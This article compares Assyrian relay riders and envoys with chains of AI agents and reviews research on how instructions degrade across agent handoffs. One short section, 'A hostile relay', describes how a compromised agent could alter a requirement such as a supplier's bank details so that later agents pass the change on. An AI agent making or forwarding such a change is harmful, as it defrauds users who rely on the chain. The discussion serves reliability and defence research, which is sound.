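# Relay Riders and Trusted Envoys: Keeping Instructions Intact Through Chains of AI Agents

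## What did the Assyrian court choose between, and how does a chain of AI agents compare?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on instructions, often with tools such as search, email or code. Many systems now run several agents together. One agent reads the user's request, divides the work and hands parts of it to others, which may hand it on again. The user deals only with the first agent. When the last agent sends an email, edits a file or pays a bill, it acts on a message that other agents have passed along. Each time the message is passed on, parts of it can be lost, added or changed, and it can reach a reader the user never had in mind.

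In the eighth and seventh centuries BC, the kings of the Neo-Assyrian Empire, whose heartland lay in what is now northern Iraq, governed more than seventy provinces, much of it by letter. They could send a letter fast, through a relay of riders who each covered one stretch of road, or slowly, with one envoy who travelled the whole way. Designers of a chain of AI agents face what looks like much the same choice, between many carriers and one. How similar the choices are depends on what each carrier could do to the message.

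### The relay and the envoy

About 3,000 letters of the Assyrian royal correspondence survive, nearly all of them from the palaces of Nineveh and Kalhu. They date from the reigns of four kings and cover no more than thirty years in total. A chapter by the historian Karen Radner in Procházka, Reinfandt and Tost's *Official Epistolography and the Language(s) of Power* (2015) describes how the letters travelled. Most official letters passed between the king and about 120 men known as the "great ones" of Assyria, who were the provincial governors and the emissaries he posted to the courts of allied rulers.

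The relay was called *kalliu*. Every governor had to maintain road stations in his province along the King's Road, the network of state routes. At each station a courier handed the letter to a new courier with a fresh pair of mules, who took it to the next. Each courier had two mules so that he would not be stranded with the letter if one went lame. The state spent heavily on these animals, which mature five years later than their parents, cannot breed and need long training. A debt note from 670 BC sets a penalty of 30 minas of silver for failing to return a mule, at a time when a slave cost a little under one mina. But mules were stronger than horses, sure-footed and good swimmers, which was useful in a country of large rivers without bridges. The stations served only the state, and merchants could not use them. Archaeologists have not yet identified any of the stations, so everything historians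 know about them comes from texts.

Before the Neo-Assyrian period, a ruler gave his message to one courier, who delivered it in person. The relay replaced that practice for urgent mail because it was faster. Radner's example is the route from Que, around modern Adana in southern Turkey, to the Assyrian heartland, about 700 km in a straight line, with ferry crossings at the Euphrates, the Tigris and several smaller rivers. Radner doubts that a letter could have made the journey in much less than five days, even with regular changes of rider and mules. Five days is a rough minimum estimated from the map, since no journey time is recorded, but popular accounts sometimes misreport it as a delivery time of "less than five days". No one in the region sent messages faster than the relay until the telegraph arrived in 1865. Stations stood some 35 to 40 km apart, so a letter from Que would have passed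 through close to twenty riders.

The riders carried sealed letters. A scribe wrote the message on a clay tablet about the size of a mobile phone, then enclosed it in a second, thin layer of clay. *When Mesopotamians sent enveloped letters* (2017), from the Centre for the Study of Manuscript Cultures in Hamburg, describes the general Mesopotamian technique. The inner tablet first dried in the sun, the sender rolled a seal across the finished envelope and wrote both names on it, and the recipient cracked it open to read the letter. In the Neo-Assyrian version, the envelope carried the letter's opening lines, which identified the correspondents. A rider could therefore see the address but could not read the rest of the letter without breaking the envelope. He could not have put the broken envelope back together, and to make a convincing replacement he would have needed a scribe's training and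 someone else's seal.

Each of the great ones received a signet ring with the imperial seal, which showed the king killing a lion, as a symbol of office and a licence to act in the king's place. Radner thinks it likely that they also used the seal as a kind of postmark, so that station staff and royal secretaries could recognise state mail at a glance. If so, the seal kept the envelope shut in a way that anyone could inspect, and also showed station staff who didn't know the sender that he had a right to use the service.

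When speed was not vital, a single envoy carried the letter the whole distance. Radner adds that the court also preferred an envoy when the message was very sensitive or when it was important that somebody make a decision on the spot. An envoy could answer questions and settle quarrels, which a tablet could not. Radner does not explain why the court preferred an envoy for sensitive messages, and none of the letters translated in the chapter gives a reason. One possible reason is that fewer people would have handled the letter. The envoy may also have been a man whom the king knew and could punish, or perhaps the most delicate part of the message was never written down.

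Andreas Fuchs's *How to Implement Safe and Secret Lines of Communication* (2018) has the title closest to this question. Shigeo Yamada, the volume's editor, describes it in the preface that accompanies another chapter, Luukko's *Anonymous Neo-Assyrian Denunciations in a Wider Context* (2018). According to Yamada, Fuchs studies Assyrian strategic thinking in a single war, King Sargon II's campaign against the kingdom of Urartu in 714 BC, using a literary letter to a god and an intelligence report from the field. Yamada's description includes no general reason for entrusting secrets to envoys. The Assyrian preference is therefore good evidence of what an experienced court did, but rather poor evidence that one trusted courier was safer.

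The Roman public post used a third design, besides the relay and the envoy. One messenger covered the whole distance and changed mounts as required, according to a Bryn Mawr Classical Review piece on another volume that Radner edited. This was presumably slower than a relay, because the messenger had to sleep, but the person who arrived could account for the entire journey.

### Four letters about mail

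Scholars cite the Assyrian letters by their number in the modern edition, the *State Archives of Assyria* (SAA). Four of the letters show the communication system working or running into problems.

Sennacherib, Sargon's crown prince, wrote the letter SAA 1 29 to his father some time before 711 BC, while Sargon was away and Sennacherib was running the country from Kalhu, then the capital. The urgent matter was Urartu, Assyria's great rival to the north, and a fort that Assyrian governors were building in Kumme, a small allied state between the two powers. Sennacherib had received two reports from Kumme. Its ruler, Ariye, had sent a messenger to report that the king of Urartu knew about the fort and had ordered his governors to capture the Assyrian governors alive. Aššur-reṣuwa, the Assyrian emissary at Ariye's court, had separately sent a letter in which he said that the Urartian king had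 returned empty-handed from a different venture, left his forces in the city of Waisi and gone on into a neighbouring state with only a few troops.

The two reports do not contradict each other, but they suggest different conclusions. Sennacherib set them out one after the other instead of blending them into one assessment, and he closed each with a line naming its author, such as "This was the report of Ariye". He also kept their admissions of ignorance. Ariye did not yet have the full details, and Aššur-reṣuwa had heard nothing yet about an invasion and did not know what the Urartians' new roads and bridges were for. Sennacherib preserved what is now called provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of content and through whose hands it came. This let his father, Sargon, weigh the word of an ally's messenger against that of his own emissary.

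Radner cites the letter as proof that the Assyrians routinely used messengers and letters side by side. That seems right, but Ariye's use of a messenger is weak evidence of which method he thought safer. He was a vassal ruler and not one of the great ones, so the relay may have been closed to him. A clearer case of choosing an envoy comes later in the same letter. When two other small states, Arzabia and Ukku, were quarrelling, Sennacherib sent his personal delegate to order the ruler of Ukku not to argue with the Arzabian and to tell him that Sennacherib himself would arbitrate between them until the king came.

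SAA 10 361 is a letter from Mar-Issar, a Babylonian scholar who travelled through Babylonia between 671 and 669 BC to reorganise temples and civic institutions for King Esarhaddon. The king trusted him, but he held no state office and so had no ring with the imperial seal. The court had arranged for him to use the relay anyway. This worked in the cities, where people knew him and his connection to the king. In the countryside, the staff of three stations sent his letters back two or three times. Mar-Issar asked the king to order those stations, under the imperial seal, to pass his letters along.

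On one reading, the station staff were doing their job. They had a rule about who could use the service and applied it by checking for a visible sign, which the stranger lacked. They could not see the arrangement made at court, so their check on the sender shut out a man the king wanted to hear from. Mar-Issar proposed a second sealed document to vouch for him.

In SAA 18 192, Illil-bani complains to King Ashurbanipal about an official who held up royal messages. He wrote from the Babylonian city of Nippur, probably between 668 and 653 BC. The king had a prefect there, Aššur-belu-taqqin, whose task was to pass on sealed documents and royal messengers. According to Illil-bani, both sat in Nippur for three or four days because the prefect refused to let them go. That was a long delay in a system that might have carried a letter 700 km in five days. When Illil-bani raised the matter, the prefect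 lifted his hand against him and threatened to behead him. Oracc's online edition, *SAA 18 192. He Threatened to Cut Off my Head*, takes its title from this threat.

According to Illil-bani's complaint, royal messengers who had to pass through Nippur were as stuck as sealed letters. Another letter, from Sargon's reign, concerns a royal envoy's complaint to the king that a road station kept too few mules. Sending an envoy avoided the need for a chain of riders, but the envoy still depended on the road stations and the officials who ran them.

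The last of the four letters apparently did not travel by the relay. Nabû-zer-ketti-lešir, who managed the production of white frit, a glassy material, had no personal link to the king. He petitioned Esarhaddon to appoint a certain man who would do him justice. Two copies of the petition survive, identical except that one, SAA 16 32, ends with a plea to whichever scribe might be reading it: "do not hide it from the king, your lord!" The petitioner also asks the scribe to speak for him before the king, and promises that the gods will speak for the scribe in return. Radner takes the copy with the plea to be a second attempt, sent after the first had achieved nothing. The petitioner must have thought that a secretary had kept the first from the king, but Esarhaddon could have heard it and ignored it.

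This suspicion also ran in the other direction. In Oracc's *SAA 19 136. My Messages Do not Reach the King*, a correspondent called Nabû-balassu-iqbi repeats a complaint the king had made to him. The king said that he sent messages but got no reply, and that Nabû-balassu-iqbi's messenger and report "are concealed from me". Neither man seems to have known who was concealing them.

These letters describe mail that officials delayed, stations refused, and a secretary possibly withheld. No one in them complains that a rider changed the words of a letter on the road, so the letters are not an argument for using a trusted envoy to avoid tampering by unknown riders. The sender would not have known the name of the man who carried his letter on the fifth stage, but they both worked for the same state. The army supplied the riders and mules, the governors maintained the stations, and the whole system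 answered to the king.

The lack of complaints about tampering is some evidence that riders rarely changed letters, though less than it first seems. One earlier scholar concluded from letters of this kind that the Assyrian postal system was "not always so well organized". Radner objects that officials wrote to the king about the unexpected and left out routine matters, so the surviving letters over-represent breakdowns. She counts only three letters that mention the workings of the stations at all, which suggests that the system mostly ran without the king's attention. Her argument is fair for delay and refusal, which the victims notice, but a well-forged tablet would have produced no complaint because the recipient would have believed it. The case that riders rarely changed letters therefore rests more on the envelope, which made alteration difficult, than on the lack of complaints.

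In Assyria, messages were rewritten where they were sent and received, not along the way. The great ones could read and write, yet they employed centrally trained scribes to compose their letters. Radner contrasts these letters with those of court scholars, who wrote their own and whose hopes and grievances come through undiluted. At the receiving end were secretaries like the one Nabû-zer-ketti-lešir begged for help. Scribes and secretaries could shape the words because they saw them, unlike the riders, who saw only the clay envelope.

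An official who answered a royal order commonly began by quoting it. When Sargon told Ṭab-ṣil-Ešarra, the governor of Assur, where to let some Arab herdsmen graze, the governor repeated the order, including the boundaries, before explaining why he thought it was a mistake. The king could see at once from such a reply whether his order had arrived as he had given it. The governors probably did this out of courtesy and for clarity, but it would also have worked as a security measure.

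### A purchase request in a chain of agents

Sargon once ordered a governor to have 700 bales of straw and 700 bundles of reeds, each bundle more than a donkey could carry, ready at the new city of Dur-Šarruken by the first day of the ninth month. If the order went by relay, its quantities, specification, place and deadline arrived exactly as the scribe had written them in the clay, because no rider needed to restate them. A user who gives an AI system a similar task can't be sure that its details will be passed on unchanged.

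Suppose an office manager types, "Buy twelve chairs for the new meeting room. Spend no more than €3,000, including delivery. Have them here by 14 March, and do not tell the suppliers what the limit is." Four agents handle the request. An orchestrator reads it and divides the work among three subagents. A research agent looks for suppliers, a quotes agent writes to them and compares their offers, and a purchasing agent places the order and pays. In many systems, every subagent reports back to the orchestrator before anything else happens. Here they work in a line, so after the request reaches the orchestrator, there are three handoffs, or hops, in which one agent passes a message to the next.

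This can go wrong without any malice. The orchestrator asks the research agent to find suppliers for twelve meeting-room chairs, needed by mid-March, on a budget of €3,000. The research agent sends three names to the quotes agent and mentions that the client has about €3,000 to spend. The quotes agent, which was not told that the limit is confidential, includes the figure in its emails so that the suppliers will take the enquiry seriously. One supplier offers a chair at €245, and the quotes agent tells the purchasing agent to order twelve for €2,940. The purchasing agent checks that the total is under €3,000 and pays. Delivery then adds €180, which brings the bill to €3,120, €120 over budget. The suppliers also now know how much the office was willing to spend.

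Each message in that sequence tolerably paraphrases what seemed to matter in the previous one. The first handoff dropped the words "including delivery" and the instruction to keep the limit quiet. By the second, "no more than" had become "about". The purchasing agent checked the order before paying, but the order passed because the agent compared the price with a number that no longer meant what the office manager had meant by it. The purchase was an unsafe commit, which is a final action that an agent carries out even though it breaks one of the user's requirements. It resulted from honest mistakes at every step. Researchers have measured how often real agents make such mistakes.

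An Assyrian relay rider only had to carry the tablet to the next station and did not need to know what it said. A subagent has to read its message, because the message contains its instructions, and it then usually writes a new message for the next agent. Rewriting a received message in other words or another format is called re-encoding. When asked to repeat a passage exactly, a language model generates it again piece by piece, usually without error, rather than copying it from its input. The ordinary software around the model can copy text exactly, because it moves the characters without a model rewriting them. Whether a message in an agent chain gets copied or rewritten therefore depends on how someone built the chain and which parts of the forwarding they left to the model.

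Integrity means that a message arrives exactly as it was sent. A message either has it or doesn't, and a machine can check without understanding the message, by comparing the two texts or by using a digital signature, a code made with a secret key that shows who signed a text and whether it has changed since. Fidelity is the degree to which a rewritten message keeps the original's meaning, and judging it requires understanding the message and how it will be used. "Budget €3,000" lacks integrity because it changes the office manager's wording. Its fidelity is fine for an agent that needs a price range to search, but dangerously poor for an agent that is about to pay.

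### What passes at a handoff

Designers of agent systems have four common ways to hand on a task, and the chairs come out differently under each.

A chain of agents can pass along the full transcript, which contains everything the user and the earlier agents have written so far. The office manager's sentence then reaches the purchasing agent word for word, if software does the copying. But by the third handoff, pages of search results and supplier emails follow the request, and the purchasing agent has to pick out one clause about delivery from all of it. Every agent also sees the whole transcript, so the quotes agent usefully receives the instruction to keep the limit secret, but it gets the limit itself too, which it does not strictly need in order to ask for prices.

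A summary makes the opposite trade-off, and it can lead to mishaps like the one above. One agent writes a short account of what the next will need, which keeps messages brief and lets a subagent concentrate on its own part of the work. But the summarising agent has to predict which details will matter two steps later, in work it will not be doing. In the example above, the orchestrator was looking for suppliers and treated the delivery charge as a minor detail.

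Structured fields replace prose with a form. The orchestrator fills in an item, a quantity of 12, a maximum total of 3,000, a currency and a latest delivery date, and software passes the entries from agent to agent unchanged. This works very well for numbers, but a condition is lost if the form has no field for it. If the designer included a field for the maximum total with delivery, the purchasing agent can compare delivered prices with the limit. If the field is just called "budget", it is again unclear whether the limit includes delivery, and the need to keep the limit confidential is lost unless someone planned a field for it. Turning the office manager's sentence into form entries is also a re-encoding, and the software will pass on any error made in that step.

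The remaining way is to hand over a pointer, where the orchestrator stores the request in a shared file and tells each subagent where to find it. The purchasing agent can then read the office manager's own words, even if the messages in between have become garbled. This only helps if the agent opens the file, and an agent that has received a clear order for twelve chairs at €245 may see no reason to. The file also needs protection, because if every agent can edit it, its text is only as reliable as the last agent to change it. And any agent that can open the file can read all of it, as with a full transcript.

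Real systems mix these. An orchestrator may send a summary together with a few fixed fields and a link to the original. The important distinction is between the parts of the instruction that are copied and the parts that an agent has reworded.

### Carriers compared

A line of Assyrian secretaries would be a closer model for most chains of AI agents than the relay of riders, which fits them poorly. Each secretary would open the envelope, read the tablet, write a new one and seal it under his own name. The king's conditions could be gone by the third tablet even though every seal was genuine.

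An envoy carrying a sealed letter did the same job as a relay rider, except that he made the whole journey himself. But the court also sent envoys to settle matters on the spot, which required someone who understood what the king wanted and could apply it to circumstances the king had not foreseen. AI agents can also interpret instructions, and people use them for much the same reason, for example to choose between three offers for office chairs. In a chain, though, every agent interprets the task, and each works from the previous agent's interpretation, while the envoy got his instructions directly from the court.

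The entries below for the rider and the envoy are partly inferred from how the envelope worked. A "copying agent" has surrounding software that forwards the original text unchanged, along with whatever the agent adds. A "rewriting agent" passes on only its own version.

| Carrier | Can it read the message? | Can it change the message? | Can it withhold the message? | Can it interpret the message? |
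|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay rider | Not without breaking the envelope | Only by forging a new tablet, envelope and seal | Yes; he or the station staff could delay it or send it back | No; he needed only the address and the seal |
| Envoy | Not a sealed letter, though the sender may have told him what was in it | Not the sealed text; he could alter anything he delivered by word of mouth | Yes, and officials on the road could hold him up too | Yes, when the court sent him to settle a matter on the spot |
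| Copying agent | Yes | Not the copied text; it can add misleading text beside it | Yes, if the decision to forward is left to the agent | Yes, for its own work; the next agent still has the original |
| Rewriting agent | Yes | Yes; every handoff produces a new text | Yes, the whole message or a single condition in it | Yes, and the next agent gets the interpretation in place of the original |

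## What does theory predict about loss over successive handoffs?

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one signal reveals about another, limits how much of the original instruction a chain of rewriting agents can deliver. Simple probability models estimate how quickly a chain falls below that limit. The limit and the estimates both depend on assumptions about the chain that a designer can sometimes change.

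### The data processing inequality

Call the office manager's request R and the messages at the three handoffs M₁, M₂ and M₃. The mutual information I(R; M) measures how much someone who reads M learns about R. If each agent sees only the message before it, then

I(R; M₃) ≤ I(R; M₂) ≤ I(R; M₁).

Under the data processing inequality, no later message can contain more information about the original than an earlier one did, however capable the agents are.

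The purchasing agent might guess that a furniture budget includes delivery and put the missing words back. The guess would often be right, but the agent would have added the same words for a manager whose limit excluded delivery, so the repaired message contains no more information about what this manager wanted than the one the agent received.

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a chain that failed in this way. A user wanted an agent system to check some website figures and, depending on the result, create a task due "next Friday". The date was Thursday 30 November 2023, and the test's designers counted 8 December as the right deadline. One agent read the figures and a second created the task. When both ran on Qwen3.5-27B, the first took "next Friday" to mean the following day and gave the second the date 1 December, which it entered. The second agent could not have questioned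 this reading because it never received the user's phrase. A single agent that had the phrase, the current date and the figures got the deadline right.

### How fast a message decays

Suppose a requirement survives each handoff with probability 0.98. It then survives five handoffs with probability 0.98⁵, or 0.90. The request for chairs contains about six requirements: twelve chairs, suitable for a meeting room, for at most €3,000, with delivery included, by 14 March, and without telling the suppliers the limit. If each requirement survives independently of the others, all six survive five handoffs with probability 0.98³⁰, or 0.55. To raise that to 0.99, agents could drop any given requirement only about once in 3,000 handoffs.

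The figure of 0.55 depends heavily on the assumption that losses are independent. If an agent that drops one requirement tends to drop others too, the losses fall on fewer chains, and the chance that everything survives rises to at most 0.90, which still leaves one instruction in ten damaged. If the losses never fell on the same chain, that chance would be 0.42.

A requirement can also be reversed. Take a yes-or-no message, such as whether the limit includes delivery, and let p be the probability that it flips at each hop. After n hops, the probability that the message is wrong is

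(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

With p = 0.05 and n = 5, this is 0.20. That is slightly below the 0.23 probability of at least one flip, because a second flip undoes the first. As the chain gets longer, the value approaches one half, the same error rate as guessing by coin toss.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of the message's bias, which is the probability that the message is right minus the probability that it is wrong. A correct message starts with a bias of 1, and each hop multiplies the bias by 1 − 2p, which is 0.9 here. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) generalize this to a message with initial bias μ₀ that passes through L hops, each with reliability γ. If no new evidence enters on the way, the final bias is γᴸμ₀. This follows directly from the model's assumption that every hop multiplies the bias by γ. Whether language models behave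 this way is an empirical question, and Liu and colleagues checked their wider theory against simulations and other researchers' results, not agent chains of their own. When agents pass on an estimate of a quantity, each hop in the model instead adds the same amount to the average squared error.

The data processing inequality allows a handoff to lose no information. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys stronger versions for noisy channels, in which each handoff must lose at least a fixed share of the information. A channel that carries a yes-or-no answer and flips it with probability p keeps at most (1 − 2p)² of the information. At p = 0.05, that is 81% per handoff, so at most 35% remains after five.

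### A hostile relay

Random mistakes and deliberate changes need separate treatment, even when their probabilities are similar. If an attacker controls each of ten relays independently with probability 0.01, the chance that they control at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A yes-or-no message that flips by accident 1% of the time at each of ten hops has a 9.1% chance of ending up wrong. But an attacker, unlike random error, can choose a profitable requirement to change, perhaps the supplier's bank details, and write the change so that the next agent will accept it.

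One hostile relay may be enough to corrupt a message, because later honest relays will pass on its change as faithfully as the rest of the message. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) put a wrong name into messages halfway along a chain of six, and the name survived the remaining hops in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the message format.

The 1% figure and the independence between agents are only illustrative assumptions. Ten agents that run on the same model probably share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on them all. If so, the chance of any compromise falls towards 1%, but when one happens, no uncompromised agent is left in the chain to notice. If each rider had a 1% chance of being a traitor, an Assyrian relay of twenty would have had an 18% chance of including at least one, but a traitor carrying a sealed tablet could have done little except fail to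 deliver it.

### A theorem about delegation, and a collapse in accuracy

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, apply the same reasoning to systems of agents. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, they consider a network in which agents receive some outside evidence and pass messages forward without loops until the last agent acts. They prove that the network's expected loss cannot be lower than that of a single decision maker who sees the same evidence and makes the best possible use of it. In a serial chain where the last agent gives a forecast that is scored with a standard logarithmic rule, the losses from the handoffs add up, and none of them can be negative.

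The theorem's single decision maker is ideal. A real model may use a long transcript badly, so the theorem does not settle whether one real agent beats several.

Ao and colleagues also ran an experiment, with a much more dramatic result than the theorem. They gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Working alone, the model answered 90.7% correctly. A chain of two agents scored 41.2%, a chain of three 43.5%, and a chain of five 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

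The design explains much of this. In the three-agent chain, only the first agent saw the question. It wrote two or three paragraphs about what the question asked and which fields of knowledge it involved. Its instructions prohibited answering but did not require it to repeat the question or the four options. The second agent reasoned about the options from those paragraphs alone, and the third chose a letter based on the second agent's text.

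The accuracies do not fit a constant loss per hop either. The single agent scored about 66 points above guessing and the pair scored 16, so adding a second agent removed three quarters of the advantage, while adding a third removed none. This looks like a chain with one very bad handoff. Zeng also attributes the collapse to stages that transform the content, and Zeng's strong model lost almost nothing over six hops when told to pass everything on. The fall from 90.7% to 22.5% is good evidence that agents can destroy a message when they aren't asked to preserve it, but it is a poor estimate of the loss in a chain built to carry instructions.

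In another version of the three-agent chain, the agents passed on a probability for each of the four options instead of prose. This version scored 75.2% on the same 50 questions, compared with 58.1% for the prose version. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference to the message format. However, the comparison changed two things at once, because the first agent also had to estimate which answer was right, something the prose version had forbidden.

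### What a message has to contain

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, offer a cleaner test because they built tasks for which they could calculate the loss exactly. In their simplest example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these probabilities, but they can tell whether the order was correct if they exchange the connector types.

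In a fuller version with capacities and temperature ratings, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right verdict in 44 of 60 cases. When software forwarded the specifications themselves to a final agent, that agent was right in all 60. Across nine settings of a related task, the loss for the larger of the two main models was within about 0.03 bits of the calculated value, so in that task the theory predicted the size of the loss as well as its direction.

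Chu and Shen call this requirement sufficiency: the message has to contain enough for the decision. Their second requirement, selection, is that the sender can pick out what the receiver needs. To test selection, they gave one agent a manual of error codes and another agent a single code to look up. When a message could hold only 64 tokens (word fragments), sending as much of the manual as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the agent with the code asked first, all 100 were correct. Asking first gave no advantage when a compact notation could fit the manual into one message. An orchestrator that writes a summary for an agent two steps later similarly has to choose what to include without having heard that agent's question.

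### When the assumptions fail

Exact copying loses nothing. In the formulas, p becomes 0 and the inequality becomes an equality, so the number of hops has no effect. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tests this with games whose rules the agents have to discover. A single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything did better than a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. When each new agent instead received the complete record of the earlier lives, the chain did as well as the single agent.

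The 300-character limit cannot explain all of the loss, since the designers could state all the rules of one game in 261 characters. Letting the writer of each note consult the complete record recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Much of the loss therefore came from basing each note on the previous one before anyone had understood the game.

Errors also vary from hop to hop and depend on one another. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traces the vast majority of a pipeline's unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. If that holds more widely, checking the first agent's work helps more than shortening the chain.

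Independence matters even more for repairing errors by repetition. If a yes-or-no message has a 1-in-48 chance of flipping at each hop, after a hundred hops it is little more reliable than a coin toss. Ling and Scarlett (2021) prove in *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* that the message can cross any number of such hops with at most a 1-in-12 chance of error at the end. The sender repeats the message, most relays forward what they receive, every fourth relay takes a majority vote over three copies, and a few vote over longer blocks. The total time grows only in proportion to the number of hops.

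The proof requires the errors in different copies to be independent, which is reasonable for electrical noise but doubtful for language models. If each of three agents independently misreads a condition 5% of the time, the majority is wrong in 0.7% of cases. If all three misread the same awkward sentences, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, which is no better than a single agent. Liu and colleagues include shared errors in their model. Real chains probably fall between the two extremes.

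Liu and colleagues expect a chain to help only when a later agent brings new evidence. In a test by Ao and colleagues, a single agent answering questions about 200 fictional entities scored 24.3% from memory and 82.7% with a tool for looking them up. They also prove that rereading the same message cannot raise the best achievable result, whereas running a test or consulting an outside source can. For instructions, though, it matters what the evidence is about. The purchasing agent can learn from a supplier's email that delivery costs €180, but not whether the office manager meant the €3,000 to cover it.

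Showing the last agent the original request answers that question, and it breaks the chain structure the inequality depends on. The agent now has R as well as M₃, so whatever the earlier agents dropped is available again. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues study a related arrangement, in which a coordinator can go back to the source records before completing a plan.

Chu and Shen's third requirement is utilization, meaning that an agent must also use the information it has. When they gave a final agent a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact form, it looked up the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room to reason, it got all 25 right.

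## How much do honest agents change a message they forward?

Researchers usually measure these changes with a version of the game of telephone. A model rewrites a text and passes the result to a fresh copy of itself or to another model, which sees only that rewrite. After a number of rounds, the experimenters compare the last text with the first. Some chains turn a news story into nonsense, while others deliver every fact intact. Most of this difference comes from what the experimenters told the models to do and how capable the models were.

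### Early telephone games

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. The chains started from 20 human-written texts and varied in model and task. Agents had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write something new, or continue it. Software then scored each version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

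The texts tended to drift toward typical values, which Perez and colleagues call attractors, a term from the study of human culture. To measure the drift, they fitted a line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = a + s × initial value.

If s is close to 1, texts that start out different remain different after 50 steps. If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it began. The strength of the attractor is 1 − |s|, and its position is a / (1 − s). Attraction was weakest when agents rephrased the text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity fell to almost zero very quickly. Length was less predictable because some models shortened texts while others padded them. Many of these shifts barely showed after one step, so testing a single handoff did not reliably predict the result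 of fifty.

A text can keep its tone, difficulty and length while every number in it changes. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the facts survived. Models translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. After each round, a separate model split the returned text into single claims and checked them against the original. In one news story, slabs fell off a lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and after a hundred, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock.

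On news articles, the factual score of Llama-3.1-8B fell more than four times as fast in chains through Thai as in chains through French. Chains that mixed languages and models in every round did worst. After ten rounds, the original supported fewer than 8% of the claims in their output.

Mohamed and colleagues conclude that distortion is unavoidable, though careful settings reduce it. One of their tests casts some doubt on whether it is unavoidable. They had a model repeatedly translate text into French and back at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At the highest temperature, the factual score kept falling for all 100 rounds. At a temperature close to zero, it dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the model had reached a wording that came through each further round unchanged. A stricter prompt, which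 forbade the model to add, omit or modify details, also slowed the loss.

### An instruction to be accurate

Researchers disagree about how much of a chain's fidelity comes simply from asking agents to be accurate. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set up a rumour chain of 15 agents to compare models with people, who usually shorten and distort a rumour as they pass it on. The researchers told each agent to pass the message along "in your own words as accurately as possible". With GPT-4, human judges thought the story had changed in only 9.5% of cases, although the messages grew longer along the chain.

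*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that use language models to simulate human groups, attributes this fidelity to the prompt. One of its six principles is that a prompt should not steer agents toward the behaviour under study, as an instruction to be accurate does. The auditors reran the rumour chain under three conditions, with 100 chains in each. In the first, the prompt kept the original instruction to be accurate. In the second, it did not mention accuracy, and in the third, it told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Software scored how closely each message matched the meaning of the original.

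Without the instruction to be accurate, similarity fell significantly faster. The auditors found no statistically significant difference between the chains with no instruction and the chains with orders to distort, but the p-value was 0.079, only a little above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the two conditions may still differ.

The bigger problem is that the auditors ran the test only on GPT-3.5. In the original experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 distorted messages even with the accuracy instruction, and human judges saw a changed story in 45.5% of cases. GPT-4 was the model that had looked faithful. The auditors' result is good evidence that the instruction helps a weak model, but we can't tell from it how much of GPT-4's fidelity came from the prompt.

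The auditors also had a different purpose from someone who builds agent systems. A researcher who simulates gossip should leave the instruction out, because people who gossip don't get one. But a designer who wants twelve chairs for no more than €3,000 can add the instruction to every handoff in one sentence, so the audit's finding is encouraging for the designer.

### Twelve facts over six handoffs

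Zeng's relay study comes closest to the handoffs in a working system. Each message was a brief about a software migration, a technical incident or a delivery. It contained twelve facts, such as who owns the job, the deadline, the budget, which step has to come first and what nobody is allowed to do. Software generated the briefs from templates with invented values, so Zeng knew what each one contained and no model could fill a gap from general knowledge. The first agent received the brief, and each of the next five received only the previous agent's message. All six had to reissue the complete handoff.

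Zeng compared five formats. Two were ordinary prose, one with no further guidance and one with a precision instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word. The third was JSON, a common data format, with six fixed headings such as people, quantities and prohibitions. The fourth split the brief into triples of subject, predicate and object. The fifth had one line per fact, each with a label the agent made up.

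The strong relay model was DeepSeek-v4-flash, and the weak one was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The strong model also graded every message in a separate step. It answered twelve questions from the message alone, and software compared its answers with the true values. Using the same grader for both relays kept differences in reading ability from affecting the comparison.

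With the strong relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. Prose with the precision instruction kept every fact in all 100 briefs, and JSON kept 99.8%. Free prose also did very well, but it was the only format that kept losing a little from one handoff to the next. Labelled lines did worst, losing 2.7% of the facts in the first message and almost none after that. Even 97.3% means about one missing fact in every three briefs, which a company that sends thousands of orders would notice. A partial rerun with a second strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, showed much the same pattern.

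Real agents do other work between receiving a message and passing it on, so Zeng also tested the strong relay when it first had to explain which item in the brief was most urgent. The agents wrote 24 to 53% more text, but the share of surviving facts changed by less than two percentage points. This distraction was fairly mild, since the extra work was about the brief itself and software removed the explanation before the next handoff. Agents may lose more facts after unrelated work, such as reading forty emails from suppliers.

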